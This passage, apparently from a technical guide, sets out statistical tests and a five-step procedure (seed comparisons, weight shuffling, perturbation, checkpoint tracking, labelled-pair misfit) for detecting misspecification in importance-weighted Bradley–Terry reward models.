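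White's 1982 paper on misspecification includes a test that needs no importance weights. As *Specification tests for non-Gaussian ML estimators* (2021) describes it, the test compares the expected Hessian with the variance of the gradient, which match in a well-specified model. For a linear Bradley–Terry reward, the gap between them is

E[m(1 − 2q) ∇d ∇dᵀ],

where m is the misfit. In the list example, the misfits of +0.15 and −0.15 cancel, so this test would not detect the misspecification with any amount of data, even though the weights clearly change the fit.

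Kato and Kawarazaki designed a test for covariate shift that uses unlabelled target data. They estimate the density ratio, fit a linear model with and without weighting by it, and test whether the coefficients agree. With 3,000 observations, their test rejected none of the five misspecified models in one simulation and all five in another. A misspecified model still passes if its two fits coincide. Kato and Kawarazaki also warn that trying different weight functions until the test rejects the model would produce false alarms.

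Their test probably has less power than it could. The formula adds the variances of the two fits, as if the fits used separate labels, but under Hausman's argument one variance should be subtracted from the other. In the first simulation, the statistic for the correct model averaged 0.27 over 13 sample sizes, far below 7, the mean of a chi-squared variable with seven degrees of freedom. In the list example with 100 pairs, adding the variances would reduce T from 9.9 to 1.5, and the test would miss the misspecification.

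### Why these tests don't work directly on deep networks

All these tests assume that training reaches a unique optimum. A deep network doesn't have one, because many parameter settings give exactly the same rewards. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but none of the outputs. Differences between parameters are then hard to interpret, and the variance matrix generally has no inverse.

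Comparing rewards instead of parameters avoids this problem, but two runs with the same importance weights still give different rewards if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines the order of the pairs and the initial values of the output layer. The variance formulas omit this variation. Training also usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so even a well-specified network can depend on the importance weights after one epoch. If the network separates the data, the loss has no minimum at finite parameter values.

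Developers can still use the tests on the last layer. A developer could train the network on half the pairs, freeze its features and run the DuMouchel–Duncan test on the other half. With 4,096 features the test would have 8,192 predictors, so it would help to reduce the features to a few dozen principal components first. The result applies only to rewards that are linear in those features, and training the whole network further might remove any misfit the test finds.

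### Step 1: Compare fits across seeds

The following procedure uses repeated training runs instead of a variance formula. It requires unlabelled probe pairs, each with two responses from the new policy to the same prompt. Before training, the developer should divide the weights by their average and recompute each one with the label swapped. If a weight changes, it depends on the label and can bias even a well-specified model.

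The first step is to train about five reward models with the weights and five without, all with different seeds. For any two models, let D be the mean squared difference between their predicted preference probabilities on the probe pairs. The size of the weights' effect, separate from seed variation, is the square root of

D(weighted, unweighted) − ½ [D(weighted, weighted) + D(unweighted, unweighted)],

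where each term averages over all such pairs of models. For example, if typical differences are 0.06 between weighted models, 0.05 between unweighted ones and 0.07 across the two groups, the weights change the predictions by about 0.043. Every comparison here is between single models, unlike in Byrd and Lipton's comparison of weightings and seeds.

To test whether the effect could be due to chance, the developer can recompute it for every way of dividing the ten models into two groups of five. There are 126 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.008. With three models per group, there are only ten ways, and the p-value cannot fall below 0.1.

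Using the same seeds in both groups may not make the comparison more precise. In the patterning experiments, Wang and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted models seed by seed, but the standard errors of the paired differences were about what independent runs would have given. Weighting also raised the standard deviation of the results across seeds on the Easy split from 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points.

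Repeating the comparison on two random halves of the data shows how much the result depends on which pairs the developer happened to collect, which changing the seed doesn't show. For each half, the developer subtracts the average unweighted reward difference from the average weighted one on every probe pair, then correlates the results across halves. In a well-specified model trained to its optimum, the correlation should be near zero. A clear positive correlation means that the weights have a systematic effect, but that effect can come from misspecification, early stopping or label-dependent weights.

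### Step 2: Shuffle the weights

Shuffling the weights among the pairs keeps the effective sample size the same but removes any connection between weight and content. If shuffled weights change the rewards as much as the real ones do, the change probably comes from added variance. In the list example with 10,000 pairs, the real weights shift the fitted probability by 0.09, but shuffled weights typically shift it by only 0.003.

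Each shuffle requires a new training run, and a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 shuffles. With fewer, the comparison is only descriptive. A developer who is training only a last layer on frozen features could run a thousand.

svytest includes a shuffling test for regression coefficients. In simulations where the weights carried no information about the outcome, it rejected 3.5 to 4.8 per cent of the time at a nominal level of 5 per cent. Those weights were mostly random, however. Policy ratios may be largest for particular kinds of pair, such as very short ones, and moving the large weights elsewhere can change the variance. A shuffle therefore gives only an approximate baseline.

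Shuffling the weights only among pairs of similar length preserves the relationship between weight and length. If the resulting rewards resemble those from the real weights, length probably explains most of the weights' effect. Neither kind of shuffle shows whether the real weights are correct.

### Step 3: Perturb the weights

The third step introduces known errors to see which ones the reward model is sensitive to:

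- Multiply every weight by 10. If this changes the rewards by more than a new seed does, optimiser settings such as gradient clipping are responsible, and the developer should fix them before interpreting the other results.
- Multiply each weight by exp(sZ), where Z is a standard normal draw that stays fixed throughout training. Repeat with several sets of draws. The spread of the results shows how much precision the noise costs, and their average should be close to the original fit if there are enough data.
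- Multiply each weight by exp(c(L − L̄)), where L is the pair's total length in tokens and L̄ its average. Run this tilt with c and −c. Half the difference between the two fits estimates the effect of a length-dependent error.

The noise and the tilt should have the same standard deviation. If L has a standard deviation of 100 tokens, setting c = 0.01 gives the tilt a standard deviation of 1 nat, which matches noise with s = 1. If the tilt still moves the rewards much further than the noise does, the cause is the tilt's dependence on length. According to the first-order formula, this happens when the misfit varies with length.

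The developer should choose c to match the suspected error, such as 0.02 for a sampler whose log-probabilities are consistently too high or too low by 0.02 nats per token. A model that is robust to a length tilt may still be sensitive to errors that vary with topic, style or source model, which need to be tested with their own tilts.

### Step 4: Follow the effect through training

At several checkpoints, the developer should repeat the comparison from step 1 and record training accuracy and the distribution of training margins. If the weights' effect shrinks after training accuracy approaches 100 per cent and the margins grow well beyond the spread of the log weights, separation is the likely reason. If the effect shrinks earlier, that suggests the model had not converged.

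Normal training may end too soon to show either pattern, so the test should include a longer run of perhaps ten epochs. A constant learning rate makes the checkpoints easier to compare, because a checkpoint halfway through a decreasing schedule is not equivalent to a shorter completed run. Counting the probe pairs that the weighted and unweighted models rank differently also helps, because predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1 as rewards grow, so differences in probability can shrink or grow even if the rankings stay the same.

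As noted earlier, agreement between the weighted and unweighted models doesn't show that either is accurate.

### Step 5: Measure misfit on labelled target pairs

The last step requires annotators to compare some of the new policy's responses. Although one label cannot reveal a pair's misfit, labels from many pairs can show whether the misfit varies with whatever causes the weight error.

Quantargo's *pf sv test* looks for a correlation between a survey regression's residuals and its weights. For preference pairs, a direct correlation would not work, because swapping the responses reverses the sign of the residual but leaves the weight unchanged. In random order, the correlation would average zero even in a badly misspecified model. The test has to include a feature that also changes sign, such as the difference in the number of lists. Calling this difference Δ, the developer can fit

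logit P(a wins) = margin + γΔ + κ(L − L̄)Δ,

where the margin is the reward model's reward for a minus its reward for b and stays fixed, and only γ and κ are estimated. If γ is not zero, the model gives lists the wrong reward on average. If κ is not zero, that mistake varies with length, so a length-dependent weight error is likely to change the reward for lists.

Suppose annotators prefer the response with more lists about 65 per cent of the time, and the misfit is +0.15 on the longer half of the sample and −0.15 on the shorter half. About 80 labelled pairs would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For misfits of +0.03 and −0.03, the same chance would require about 2,000 pairs. As with survey weights, a very large sample can make a tiny correlation statistically significant, so the size of κ matters more than its p-value.

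Overfitting can also cause misfit. Repeating the calculation with models trained on different halves of the data helps to distinguish overfitting from misspecification, which should produce a similar pattern each time. The calculation can miss misfit related to features the developer didn't include.

### Interpreting the results

The table shows the pattern to expect from each explanation. "Repeatable" means the change has the same direction in both halves of the data.

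| Explanation | Real and shuffled weights | Noise and tilt | Longer training | Misfit on target pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-specified, with enough data | Neither has much effect | Neither has much effect | Still little effect | Close to zero |
| Misspecified | Real weights have a repeatable effect, shuffled weights don't | Tilt has a repeatable effect, noise averages out | Effect persists | Varies with the driver of the weight error |
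| Short of data | Both have effects that differ between halves | Both have effects that differ between halves | Effect may grow as the model overfits | Present, but differs between halves |
| Separated | Real weights have an effect early in training | Tilt has an effect early in training | Effect on rankings shrinks as margins grow | Can still be large |
| Stopped before converging | Real weights have a repeatable effect | Tilt has a repeatable effect | Effect shrinks before the data are separated | Often present, because margins are still too small |

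A reward model can match more than one row, for example if it separates most prompts but has conflicting labels on others. A misspecified model can also look well-specified if its misfit is unrelated to the weights. Then these weight errors do little harm, but others might do more.

No published study seems to run the whole procedure on a reward model. Wang and colleagues carried out part of step 1, but with learned weights instead of policy ratios. The flattening comparison by Ackermann and colleagues resembles step 3 but lacks the controls mentioned earlier. Byrd and Lipton did something close to step 4, but with classifiers.

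The compute required may be one reason. With only five shuffles, the procedure takes about 30 training runs, not counting any repeats on halves of the data. A developer could do most of these runs on a smaller model from the same family, but its lower capacity might make it more misspecified, and therefore more sensitive to weight errors, than the model they plan to use.
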